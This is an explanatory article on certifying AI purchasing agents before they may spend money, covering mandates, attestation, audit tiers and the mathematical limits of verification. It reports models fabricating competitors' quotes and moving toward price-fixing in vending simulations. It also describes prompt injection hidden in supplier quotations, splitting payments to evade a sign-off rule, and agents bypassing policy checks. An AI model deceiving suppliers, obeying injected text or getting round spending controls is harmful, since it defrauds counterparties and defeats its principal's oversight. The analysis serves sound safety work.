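# Certifying AI agents before they may spend money: attestation, audits and their limits

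## What a check on an economic agent can claim

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works in a loop. The model plans a step, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result before planning the next step. An economic agent is an AI agent that can commit money or enter contracts without someone approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Walmart, for example, already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. People still negotiate on behalf of the suppliers.

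The power to transact matters more here than the software's capability. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws the same boundary. It excludes a fluent customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation but may include a simple script with authority over a wallet.

Several proposals would let an agent hold funds only after somebody has certified that its aims and limits conform to the written rules and goals it is supposed to follow. How reliable such a certificate is depends on what is being certified. Proving who owns an agent is mostly a matter of records and cryptography, but certifying what it will do next week means predicting the behavior of a system that can give different answers to the same question.

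### The parts of an agent, and why anyone would check them

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, turns its text into actions, and can pause for human approval. The scaffold supplies tools and memory. An economic agent also needs instructions, usually a standing text that the model reads first, and a payment credential such as a card token, a bank login or the key to a digital wallet.

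Different people control the parts of an agent. The model's developer can replace the model, the firm rewrites the instructions, and a tool may belong to a third company. Memory fills with outside text, including whatever suppliers write in their emails. It is therefore hard to define what certifying "the agent" covers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the trained model, the configured deployment, the running process and the delegated authority, because each has its own lifetime. A model stays the same until someone retrains it, while a running process may last seconds, and one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once.

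There are three main reasons to check an agent before it pays rather than afterwards. First, payments happen at machine speed, so a person who reviews them the next morning is too late to stop them. Second, some payments cannot be reversed. Gong lists irrecoverable transfers to the wrong recipient among the main risks, and Reid and colleagues point out that even an ordinary commitment to another firm is hard to undo once that firm has shipped goods or set aside stock, since any remedy then requires negotiation or the courts. Third, neither buyer nor supplier can inspect the design or settings of the other's agent, or its state during the deal.

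There is also a commercial reason to want a quick check. Gong observes that an agent that needs a single piece of data cannot wait for two firms to sign a contract and open an account, yet no sensible firm would give it an unlimited corporate card.

### An invented purchasing agent

Take an invented case. A manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that makes 200 payments a month within a monthly budget of $10,000, so about $50 a payment. Its policy has four rules:

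1. Buy from approved suppliers only.
2. Make no payment above $2,000 without sign-off.
3. Never deceive a supplier.
4. Seek the best value for the firm.

A constraint is a part of the policy that limits single actions. The supplier rule and the sign-off rule are among the easiest constraints to apply, because the payment request contains nearly all the information needed. Software in front of the wallet compares the payee with a list and the amount with $2,000, checks for a sign-off where one is required, and lets the payment through or blocks it. The monthly budget also needs a running total. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses such a cap as a counter. If *s* is the sum already spent in the period, *v* the new payment and *c* the cap, the payment goes through only when *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. If the agent has already spent $9,940, the software blocks a $75 invoice. Gong recommends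 placing such limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the rest of the agent misbehaves.

These checks enforce only the rules as written, which can cover less than the firm wanted. Suppose the agent needs a $3,600 machine part and orders it as two payments of $1,800, each of which passes the sign-off rule. The firm can add a second counter, per supplier and per week, but only after somebody has thought of splitting payments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agents' limits, describes this as a gap between the safety of single actions, which most existing systems verify, and the safety of the whole task. It finds no current system that bridges this gap reliably at scale.

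The honesty rule is also a constraint, since it forbids particular acts. But a payment record contains only a payee, an amount and a date, so someone or something has to read the agent's negotiation messages and judge them. Ray draws the same distinction with a hypothetical assistant that handles email and transfers. Data can settle whether a transfer exceeds its cap, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information, and that judge will miss some violations and raise some false alarms. Deception is arguably harder to judge, because it depends on facts outside the message. "Another distributor has quoted us less" is a lie only if no such quote exists. The manufacturer could make the agent log every quote and compare its claims with the log, which would catch that lie but not a misleading hint of larger orders to come.

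The example has some basis in testing. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark of that name as a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes while negotiating in one of Andon's vending tests. A supplier list and a spending cap would have allowed the resulting payments.

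The value rule is a goal that no single payment can satisfy or break. If the agent pays 10% more than it needs to on everything it buys, the firm loses about $900 a month, but each invoice of about $50 looks normal. To find the loss, someone has to compare many purchases with the alternatives available at the time and judge how much a faster delivery or a sturdier part was worth. A reviewer can reasonably be expected to do this at the end of the quarter, but a filter that has a fraction of a second to check one invoice can't.

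### Five claims

A check on this agent could support any of five claims. They run from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | What makes it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability: who answers for the agent | A credential that ties the agent to a legal person | A change of owner; a stolen or shared key |
| Authority: what the agent may do | A mandate signed by the principal | Expiry, revocation or a changed limit |
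| Software: what the agent runs | A signed measurement of the loaded code and model | An update to anything the measurement covers |
| Behaviour: how the agent will act | Tests in conditions close to real use, and records of past conduct | A new model, tool or instruction, or unfamiliar suppliers |
| Objective: what its choices tend to bring about | No accepted proof; behaviour across many situations and study of the model's workings give partial evidence | The same changes, perhaps with no visible sign |

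**Accountability.** A supplier who ships goods to the manufacturer's agent wants to know whom to invoice and, if necessary, whom to sue. The agent has no legal standing, so the credential has to identify someone who does. Changing the agent's model or tools doesn't affect this claim, but copying and delegation are bigger worries. Hundreds of instances can present the same credential, and Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed protocol that can prove which human authorised the final act once a job has passed through several agents.

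**Authority.** A mandate is a signed, limited and revocable statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the human owner signs a record containing the agent's identifier and public key, the capabilities granted (such as payment or negotiation), the largest amount the agent may move on its own, an expiry date, and a hash of the policy (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the policy file). The recipient checks the signature against the owner's known key, then the expiry date, then whether the capabilities fall within the policy's scope.

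The manufacturer's record would include a $2,000 limit and a fingerprint of all four rules. The fingerprint shows which text the owner signed, but it is not evidence that the agent follows the text. It covers "never deceive a supplier" in the same way as the spending limit. Gong also warns against the opposite confusion, since an agent may be technically able to make a trade that nobody has permitted. The payment industry calls checks on an agent's identity, owner and authority "Know Your Agent".

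An agent's authority can lapse during a deal. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, notices days later that the figure should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent, which read its limit only at the start of the negotiation, closes the deal at a price above the new limit. A check when the agent committed to the purchase would have caught this.

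Some designs therefore attach the evidence to each action rather than to the agent. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent must collect signed statements from independent sources, such as the testing system and the security scanner, before it can release new software. Each statement names the one action it covers and has an expiry time, and a central hub rejects the request if any statement is missing, expired or issued for a different action. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that, before an action is carried out, the agent attach a short mathematical proof that the action satisfies a formal rule. Either method would suit the supplier rule and the sign-off rule well, but someone would first have to write a formal rule for "best value".

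**Software.** In hardware attestation, a chip signs a claim about the software that is running. One scheme that Otsuka and colleagues survey writes a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model voids the identity. This is an advantage over a model card, the description that developers publish with a model, because nothing ties a model card to the model in use. The scheme also makes it easy to detect when the claim has lapsed, which is not true of the two harder claims.

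The measurement cannot detect that an agent has taken on someone else's instructions if its code stays the same. Suppose a supplier hides a line in a quotation telling any AI reader to prefer its products, an attack known as prompt injection. The model reads the line as part of its input and may act on it. The signature is still valid because the code and the model's parameters have not changed, and Otsuka and colleagues note that protected hardware would go on faithfully running the hijacked agent.

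Because the same input can produce different outputs, an honest claim about an agent's behaviour gives a rate and the test conditions. For the manufacturer, the claim might be that the agent made a false statement in four of 500 test negotiations with this model, these instructions and suppliers of this kind. An agent's statement that it understands a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule. TechRepublic reports that in Andon's test, Claude Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate American competition law but later moved towards similar coordination.

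The conditions of a check matter a great deal when the model changes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely dropped. For example, it made a false statement to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote. These are simulations, and their results may not carry over to a real purchasing department. Still, a manufacturer that had tested its agent on Opus 4.8 and then accepted the newer model would have had no grounds to rely on the old result, even with the four rules and the $2,000 limit unchanged. New tools raise the same problem. Reid and colleagues add that risk assessors often refuse to approve broad agents because nobody can list in advance what such an agent might do, and that firms usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do until a conventional assessment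 fits.

An agent's objective is what its choices in fact tend to bring about, which may differ from what it was told to pursue. A claim about the objective is roughly a claim about behaviour that must also hold outside the test, including with unfamiliar suppliers, under pressure, and when nobody is monitoring the agent. Two agents with identical clean records can have different objectives. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 declined unethical actions in the vending simulation apparently out of fear of bad consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons for behaving well. If those descriptions are right, the two might behave differently once there is no risk of punishment. But the evidence is the models' own written reasoning, which is itself an output and may not be what drives their choices.

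The purchasing agent might pick up a preference for one approved supplier, from its training or from something in its memory, while keeping its payments small and its messages truthful and finding a plausible reason for each choice. Otsuka and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can satisfy every constraint on its behaviour while pursuing the wrong objective, and that no check on those constraints will reveal it. A long enough comparison of prices might reveal the agent's preference if the supplier is expensive.

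### Attestation, audit and certificate

An attestation is a signed claim about an agent that a third party can check. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard on conformity assessment, uses the word for a statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. The text reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that the statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Anyone can issue an attestation, including the firm that runs the agent, but the standard reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains.

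In an audit, someone independent of an agent and its developer examines either of them against a standard. A certificate is the published result of an audit or test, which others rely on without repeating the work. In the manufacturer's case, the bank's software might verify the signed mandate 200 times a month, which is attestation and takes almost no time. An outside firm might spend two weeks reading a sample of negotiations and comparing prices, which would be an audit. If the firm published its finding and suppliers then dealt with the agent because of it, they would be relying on a certificate.

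Usage in the field is looser than this. *AESP* calls its signed mandate an "identity certificate", and the certificates in *Cryptographic certificates of validity* are proofs about single actions. Neither requires anyone to have examined how the agent behaves, so a supplier told that an agent is "certified" learns very little until it knows which of the five claims the certificate covers. If the claim is about behaviour, the supplier also needs to know which model version, instructions and tools the auditor tested, and when, because the signature will still verify after the manufacturer has changed the model, instructions and tools.

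## Designs that tie spending rights to audit scores

One way to deal with outdated certificates is to tie spending rights to recent test results and reduce those rights as the results age. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) sets out a full design of this kind. An agent undergoes three audits, and its lowest score determines its tier. The tier determines which deals the agent may make and how much it may have at stake. Baxi, an independent researcher, proposes this as an alternative to trusting agents with money because they do well on capability tests such as exams and coding problems.

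### What the three audits measure

An auditor uses the Compression-Decay Comprehension Test to check whether a model keeps to its instructions as the prompt gets shorter. The model receives a prompt at five levels of compression, and its score for constraint compliance is the worst of the five results. Baxi takes the minimum because failures cluster in the middle of the range. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), which introduced the test, reports a U-shaped curve in 97.2% of experiments, with models breaking instructions most often when the prompt had about 27 words and less often when it had two or three. The paper attributes this mainly to training for helpfulness, since removing helpfulness signals raised compliance by 598% on average. The experiments cover only nine models and eight concepts. A purchasing agent also reads a standing policy and long email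 threads, so it is unclear how much its behaviour at 27 words matters.

The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test gives the score for epistemic robustness. The auditor questions the model over five turns and ends with an invented claim presented with false authority. The score averages the model's resistance to the fabrication and its stability under pressure. Baxi's printed formula mistakenly adds the rate at which the model *accepts* fabrications, although the text explains that a lower rate is better and that one minus the rate is the right term. Even with the corrected formula, a model that accepts every invented claim but otherwise stays stable scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. A purchasing agent with that score could believe every forged note from the finance director. This result is also hard to reconcile with Baxi's principle that strength in one area must not make up for failure in another.

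The Action-Gating Test produces the score for behavioural alignment. It puts the model through five turns of argument about an ethical dilemma, with conflicting hypothetical facts and invented pressure from institutions. The score is a product:

AS = ACT × III × (1 − RI) × (1 − PER)

Here III measures how well the model takes in new information, RI how rigid its reasoning is, and PER how much of its ethical talk is for show. ACT is 1 if the model changes its position or its stated confidence drops by at least two points, and 0 otherwise. If ACT is 1, III is 0.8, and the penalties RI and PER are each 0.2, the score is about 0.51.

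The ACT term can penalize an agent for correctly refusing to spend money. If an auditor poses as head office and presses a purchasing agent to pay an unapproved supplier, the agent should keep refusing. But if its confidence never drops, ACT is 0 and so is the whole score. Some of the pressure in the test consists of new facts that a good reasoner should weigh, so changing its answer is often reasonable. Still, the score can't distinguish stubbornness from justified firmness. Of the seven models tested, the two with the highest marks for reasoning quality, o3 and GPT-5, had the lowest alignment scores, at 0.468 and 0.458. Baxi interprets this as evidence that good reasoning and adaptability are separate. It might also mean that strong reasoners are harder to talk out of a correct answer.

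A fourth measure, the rate at which the model produces confident statements that its information doesn't support, doesn't affect the tier directly, but a bad result triggers a repeat of all three audits.

Language models also score the audits. Baxi requires at least three judges of different designs. Their agreement must be moderate or better but not nearly perfect, since judges who always agree may share a blind spot. In earlier work, such a jury reached a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This suggests the judges read answers in similar ways, but not that their scores predict how an agent handles money. None of the tests, as Baxi describes them, involves a purchase.

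Baxi's case for auditing robustness separately rests on the finding that robustness has almost no correlation with capability, but the evidence is thin. Baxi reports a correlation of 0.083 between model size and performance on the fabrication test across nine models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. Size is also only a rough proxy for capability. If robustness and capability turn out to rise together, the audits would still measure something useful, but there would be less reason to prefer them to ordinary benchmarks.

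### From scores to a spending limit

Each score climbs a ladder of thresholds, and the agent's tier is the lowest rung that any of its three scores reaches:

tier = min(*g*₁(CC), *g*₂(ER), *g*₃(AS))

CC, ER and AS are the three scores, and each *g* turns a score into a tier. Baxi leaves the thresholds open, so this example uses invented ones of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for tiers 1 to 5, the same for every score. An agent that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 gets tier 2, because Baxi's weakest-link rule uses the lowest of the three tiers. The rule is meant to prevent the agent from getting tier 3 on the strength of its average score, 0.67.

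Certified scores then decay. After *t* days, the system multiplies each score by e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the decay rate. At an illustrative rate of 0.01 a day, the factor after 30 days is 0.74.

| Audit score | On day 0 | Tier | After 30 days | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint compliance | 0.80 | 4 | 0.59 | 2 |
| Epistemic robustness | 0.70 | 3 | 0.52 | 2 |
| Behavioural alignment | 0.50 | 2 | 0.37 | 1 |
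| **Agent's tier** | | **2** | | **1** |

The agent drops to tier 1 on day 23. At this rate, even an agent with three perfect scores would keep tier 5 for only ten days. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, though Baxi describes it as slow at first and faster later. The alignment score in the example loses 0.13 in the first 30 days and 0.10 in the next 30.

A tier unlocks kinds of action as well as money. Baxi ranks five kinds of action: small pre-approved tasks, contracts with verified objectives, contracts that the agent negotiates on its own, the creation of sub-agents, and self-modification. If each kind needs the tier of the same number, the agent in the example can't do the purchasing job, because negotiating with suppliers needs tier 3. Each tier also has a budget ceiling, which limits the total penalties the agent would owe if it broke all its open contracts.

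The decay rate is a policy choice. A model with unchanged parameters is the same model after 30 days, so the falling score stands in for unreported changes. Baxi checks for one kind of change directly, by storing a hash of the agent's architecture and parameters in its registration record. Any modification to these voids the certificate, so an agent that used its tier 5 right to alter its own parameters would lose the certificate that gave it the right. But the hash does not cover instructions, tools or memory. If the manufacturer rewrote the agent's instructions the day after the audit, the certificate would stay valid with its score barely reduced. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an earlier proposal for third-party certificates, covers more changes. It ties each certificate to the agent's technical specifications and operating environment, and the developer must repeat the certification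 procedure when either changes.

Random audits supplement the decay. At each time step, the chance of a spot audit is 1 − e^(−μ*d*), where *d* is the time since the last audit and μ is higher for higher tiers. If the system draws once a day and μ is 0.01, an agent's chance of an audit is 1% on the first day and 26% on day 30 if it has not yet been audited. More than half of agents would be audited within 12 days, and only about 1% would go 30 days without an audit. An agent that fails drops immediately to the tier its new scores support. Baxi concedes that the full set of audits is expensive to run and suggests using cheap screening tests to decide when it is needed.

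Separate limits on delegation prevent a highly certified agent from lending its rights to an uncertified one. An agent may delegate a task only to an agent that holds the required tier. The first agent stays liable for violations, and the delegation goes into its audit record. When a task passes through several agents, the lowest tier among them applies to the whole chain. Baxi proves from this that agents with different weaknesses can't combine their strengths to reach a higher tier.

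The proof covers only tasks that agents formally delegate to one another, so it doesn't cover two agents that fix prices by message. Baxi lists coordinated bidding and shifting coalitions among the open problems. The budget ceiling also applies to each agent separately, so a firm with ten agents at tier 2 can spend up to ten times the ceiling. *AESP*, the payment protocol with the owner-signed mandate, is stricter because every payment by a sub-agent also counts against its parent's budget. The top agent and all the agents below it therefore can't together spend more than the top agent's budget.

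### Three theorems

Baxi's first theorem is that an agent's exposure, the sum of the penalties in its open contracts, never exceeds the ceiling for its tier. The proof is short because the ceiling is already a rule of the system. The bound would hold even if the operator assigned tiers by lottery, since the audits affect only which ceiling an agent gets.

The bound also covers only penalties, the amounts that contracts make the agent pay, which may be far less than the damage. The theorem applies at every moment, including when a certificate decays. Suppose the ceiling is $10,000 at tier 2 and $1,000 at tier 1, and the agent in the example has $8,000 in penalties outstanding on day 22. When it drops to tier 1 on day 23, that amount is eight times its new ceiling, unless somebody cancels contracts that suppliers may already be working on. Baxi leaves the enforcement of ceilings to future work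 and suggests deposits, escrow or public audit records.

In the second theorem, Baxi claims that a profit-seeking agent gains more from improving its weakest robustness score than from becoming more capable. The profit formula splits each tier's rewards equally among the agents qualified for it and doesn't include capability, so becoming more capable adds no profit by assumption.

Real customers tend to give more work to better suppliers. Suppose ten agents at tier 2 split $1,000 a month equally, earning $100 each. If the money were instead divided by output, an agent that became twice as fast as the other nine would earn 2/11 of it, about $182. If reaching tier 3 would add only $60, its developer would gain more by spending the money on speed, which adds $82. The formula also leaves out the cost of improving robustness, and improvements too small to change the tier earn nothing, such as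 raising the weakest score from 0.5 to 0.55.

Baxi notes that the incentive to climb weakens if most of the demand is for tier 1 work, since climbing then adds little income, or if many agents reach the upper tiers, since each then gets a smaller share. Baxi expects the result to hold in mature markets and warns against assuming it in young or concentrated ones. The theorem does establish that crossing a threshold raises an agent's income when the higher tier has paying work and the agent's other scores already qualify. Because this reward depends on the score, a developer who learned to pass the audits without making the agent more robust would also receive it. Baxi's defences against this are test questions that keep changing, unpredictable audit dates and certificates that expire.

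The third theorem, that the system's overall safety never falls as the economy grows, is false by the paper's own definition. The safety index is the average of the agents' lowest scores, weighted by exposure. Take an economy with a total exposure of 100, all of it held by agents at 0.9. The index is 0.90. Now a new agent enters with an exposure of 20 and a lowest score of 0.5, enough for tier 2 in the example:

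(100 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) / 120 = 0.83

Baxi proves that the newcomer's own contribution is not negative, but the average can still fall. A student who scores 50% adds marks to the class total but lowers a class average of 90%. Any entrant whose lowest score is below the current index lowers the index, and the gate admits many such agents by design. The change is larger in absolute terms. If we multiply each exposure by the gap between the score and 1, the total rises from 10 to 20.

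The index can also fall without any newcomers. At the rate used above, an agent certified at 0.95 decays to 0.90 in five days. It stays in tier 5 with the same ceiling, so its exposure need not shrink to compensate. The weaker claim that the index can't fall below 0.2 does hold if agents below tier 1 can't hold contracts, because every agent with any exposure then has a lowest score of at least 0.2. Raising the thresholds would raise this floor.

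### What Baxi leaves out

Baxi calls the restriction to machine-checkable tasks the most significant limitation. Every contract needs constraints that software can verify and a function that marks the output as pass or fail. The manufacturer's supplier list and $2,000 sign-off rule would qualify, but "never deceive a supplier" and "seek the best value" would not, at least as worded. Baxi suggests that a person could co-sign for the parts that software can't verify, or audit them afterwards, and that the agent would need a higher tier to make up for the weaker checks. Tasks that can't be reduced to formal rules would otherwise stay in an ungoverned economy alongside the certified one. Baxi compares this to over-the-counter trading next to a regulated exchange.

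The restriction also makes the audits less useful. Where software can check a payment before it leaves the wallet, the manufacturer has less need to predict the agent's behaviour. Audits are most useful for judgments that nobody can automate, and the design excludes those. Some conditions fall in between, such as a delivery deadline, which software can verify only after the agent has made the commitment.

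Nobody has yet tested the system in a simulation or a pilot. Baxi proves the theorems under idealised assumptions and says that realistic markets with strategic agents still need study. The thresholds need calibration, since low ones admit unsafe agents and high ones stop useful trade. If a central authority set them, it might favour established firms. A vote among participants might lower them, and an automatic rule based on current scores would give everyone a reason to manipulate those scores.

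### Certification that limits a platform's right to refuse

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts from a different dispute, in which a customer authorises an agent to shop through her account and the platform wants to block it. If the platform always decides, developers invest too little in good agents, because the platform can block them after the money is spent. If the customer always decides, the platform and other users may be harmed by unsafe automation. Zhang and Xu propose a public risk threshold. The platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if its expected risk is at or below the threshold, but it keeps its veto over riskier agents. In Baxi's design, a certificate gives the agent permission to spend. Here it also takes away the platform's power to refuse the agent for being automated, so a wrong certificate exposes the platform to harm it might otherwise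 have prevented.

In the model, risk falls as the developer invests:

*K* = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁*i*)

*K* is the expected risk, *i* the investment, ρ₀ the risk with no investment and ρ₁ the efficiency with which investment reduces it. In the main simulation, ρ₀ is 0.15 and ρ₁ is 2. The best threshold is 0.0305, which requires an investment of 1.96, compared with 1.01 when the platform decides and 1.08 when the customer does. The welfare lost relative to the ideal outcome is 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under customer control and 9.5% under certification. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and warn against reading the results as estimates.

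In Zhang and Xu's model, certification helps mainly because developers invest more when they can count on access. In their illustration of online commerce, scaled to an assumed $50 billion a year, recovered productive investment contributes $3.73 billion and direct risk reduction $0.05 billion. This result depends on a simplification they acknowledge, which is that a single number stands for both useful capability and compliance, so a developer who improves one improves the other. Baxi assumes that capability and robustness are almost unrelated. The two models therefore support certification on nearly opposite assumptions, and neither includes field data from agents that handle money.

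Zhang and Xu are more cautious than Baxi about how much certification improves an agent. When the threshold demands more than a developer would otherwise invest, a developer who chooses to certify invests just enough to pass. The threshold they find best is so strict that some developers might not seek certification, and they suggest that subsidies, compliance bonds or lower access fees may be necessary.

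Zhang and Xu also allow for errors by the certifier. If the measured risk is the true risk plus random noise, a certifier who wants more confidence must in effect apply a stricter standard. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the certifier wants a 90% chance that the measured risk falls within the 0.0305 threshold. The true risk must then be at most about 0.018, which raises the required investment from 1.96 to about 3.7. Because some unsafe agents will still pass and some safe ones will fail, Zhang and Xu want monitoring, liability and suspension rules for the agents that pass, and appeals and fresh reviews for those refused.

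The proposed certificates cover particular tasks. Permission to compare products would not include permission to pay, and an agent allowed to plan a trip would not automatically be allowed to book or cancel one. The standard is stricter for actions that are irreversible or involve large sums. Task-specific certificates seem more useful to the manufacturer than a general tier, since an agent might compare prices well but negotiate dishonestly. An auditor can directly examine most of the listed requirements, such as reliable logs, proof of the user's authorisation, limits on data collection and a procedure for stolen credentials. These requirements mainly provide evidence about accountability and authority, and less about how the agent will behave.

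The model leaves open who should certify agents. A platform knows its own systems but may compete with the agents it judges. Government certification avoids that conflict but may be too slow for software that changes every few weeks. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with agent providers.

### Suspension, revocation and the signed policy

An expiry date alone is little help when an agent starts misbehaving halfway through its term. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) outlines a certification life cycle with six states: uncertified, provisionally certified, fully certified, under review, suspended and revoked. The certificate would record the agent's identifier, capability tier, test scores, auditor, date and expiry conditions. Unusual behaviour in the operating data could trigger a new examination, and a serious safety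 incident could lead to emergency revocation. A suspended agent could regain full certification after repairs, but no new contract could name a revoked agent.

In March, the developer of the purchasing agent's model installs a new version without announcing it, and the agent's answers to a standard set of questions begin to shift. Under Baxi's design, the certificate would keep losing value at the usual rate unless a spot audit happened to catch the change or somebody reported the new parameters. Ruan would have the platform compare the answers with a stored statistical profile and suspend the agent until new tests are complete. A minor update would need a shorter set of tests, while a major one would need full certification, a new identifier and the other parties' consent to transfer any open contracts.

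Much of this is still a research programme. Ruan writes that the life cycle "lacks a formal protocol" and lists designing one as a research task, including deciding how unusual an agent's behaviour must be to trigger a review. The design also doesn't settle what happens to an agent's current contracts during a review, and Baxi's system has the same gap when a certificate decays. If the purchasing agent has 40 orders outstanding, freezing it may harm suppliers who did nothing wrong. Ruan's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it promotes the platform and token of the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works.

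The policy hash in *AESP*'s owner-signed certificate shows only which policy the owner named, though it also lets the software reject a substitute. Whether the agent obeys the policy depends on separate software that checks each request before signing a payment. There are eight checks:

- the amount
- the time of day
- the recipient
- the blockchain
- the payment method
- whether this is a first payment
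- the balance left afterwards
- the daily, weekly and monthly budgets

None of them would apply the rule against deceiving suppliers.

Even for spending rules, the protection holds only if the agent has no other route to the signing software. The protocol's designer states this as an assumption about deployment and accepts that a compromised agent with direct access could bypass the policy entirely. The certificate would look the same in both cases, so a supplier who verifies it learns nothing about how the owner installed the software.

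The owner can also weaken the protection by accident. When an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one. If the manufacturer adds an emergency policy with a $10,000 limit and forgets to restrict its recipients, a $9,000 payment to an unknown supplier goes through despite the ordinary rules. Requests that fail the checks go to a person, who may start approving them without reading them if 50 arrive in half an hour. The owner can freeze an agent at any time, but this doesn't recall payments the software has already signed and released.

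*AESP* comes with working code and 208 software tests, which show that the components run as specified. Its designer aims to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The planned trial will use 1,000 synthetic attack requests and 500 legitimate ones. About 50 of the attacks would each pass all eight checks and look suspicious only as a group, for example by using up the day's budget within minutes. The designer has not yet reported any results.

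## What mathematics and statistics say can be verified

Baxi's tiers require tests that predict how an agent will behave, while *AESP*'s payment checks need only detect requests that break a written limit. Results from computer science and statistics provide much stronger support for the claim that checks can detect such requests than for the claim that tests can predict an agent's behaviour.

### Rice's theorem and its scope

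Claims that nobody can verify an AI system often start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem covers safety, which is a property of behaviour, but not properties of how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out, for example, that it is easy to decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

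Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They avoid having to define what people want by assuming a judge function that takes an agent's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They then ask whether a verifier could read any agent's code and decide whether the judge would accept every output the agent might produce.

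Suppose a company sells such a verifier for the rule "never deceive a supplier". A programmer could write a purchasing agent that runs the verifier on the agent's own code. If the result is "never deceives", the agent deceives the next supplier. If the result is "deceives", the agent stays honest forever. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no verifier can be right about every agent.

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must be right about every program. It still allows proofs about one particular program, or about a family of programs designed to make proofs possible. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and recommend starting from a few components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a related method called proof-carrying code. The programmer supplies a formal proof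 with the program, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker may reject a safe program that arrives without a proof, so it doesn't have to be right about every program.

A programmer could plausibly assemble the software in front of the manufacturer's wallet from proven parts, since it only compares payees and amounts with stored values. The language model was trained instead of assembled from such parts. For such models, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on every output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. The judge then accepts everything the combined system does, however the model behaves. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For the supplier rule, the judge only has to look up a name in a list, but nobody has a function that reliably identifies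 honest emails.

Another limit on Rice's theorem is that real computers are finite. If a program always stops and its input is *L* bits long, a verifier can try all 2^*L* inputs. This is realistic for a filter that checks payment requests. If each request consists of a 16-bit supplier number and a 24-bit amount, there are about 1.1 trillion possible requests, and a computer that tries a million per second would finish in 13 days. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for a model that reads emails, because an email of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^8000 possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

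An agent might also loop forever, in which case the judge never receives a final output. Melo and colleagues propose preventing this with a hard limit on the number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system gives no general guarantee. No procedure can confirm every rule that holds across all finite systems, and an agent that rewrites itself may become a different system after each check. On this view, certification can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The objection seems less serious for a purchasing agent than for the self-improving general intelligence Gumbau Mezquita has in mind, because the certifier examines one agent with a fixed model and can demand another examination when the model changes. Each new examination still faces the difficulty of checking even one system.

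### The cost of checking one network

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how much computation verification takes. One of the earliest concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but every known method of finding one, or of showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

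The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good algorithm can skip most of them in favourable cases, and the paper by Katz and colleagues also presented a solver for verifying such networks.

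Most large language models use a different architecture, the transformer. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin studied the problem of deciding whether a simplified transformer accepts any input at all. If "accepts" stands for "pays an unapproved supplier", this is the question a certifier would ask. The paper proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in less than doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2^*N*) for a network of size *N*.

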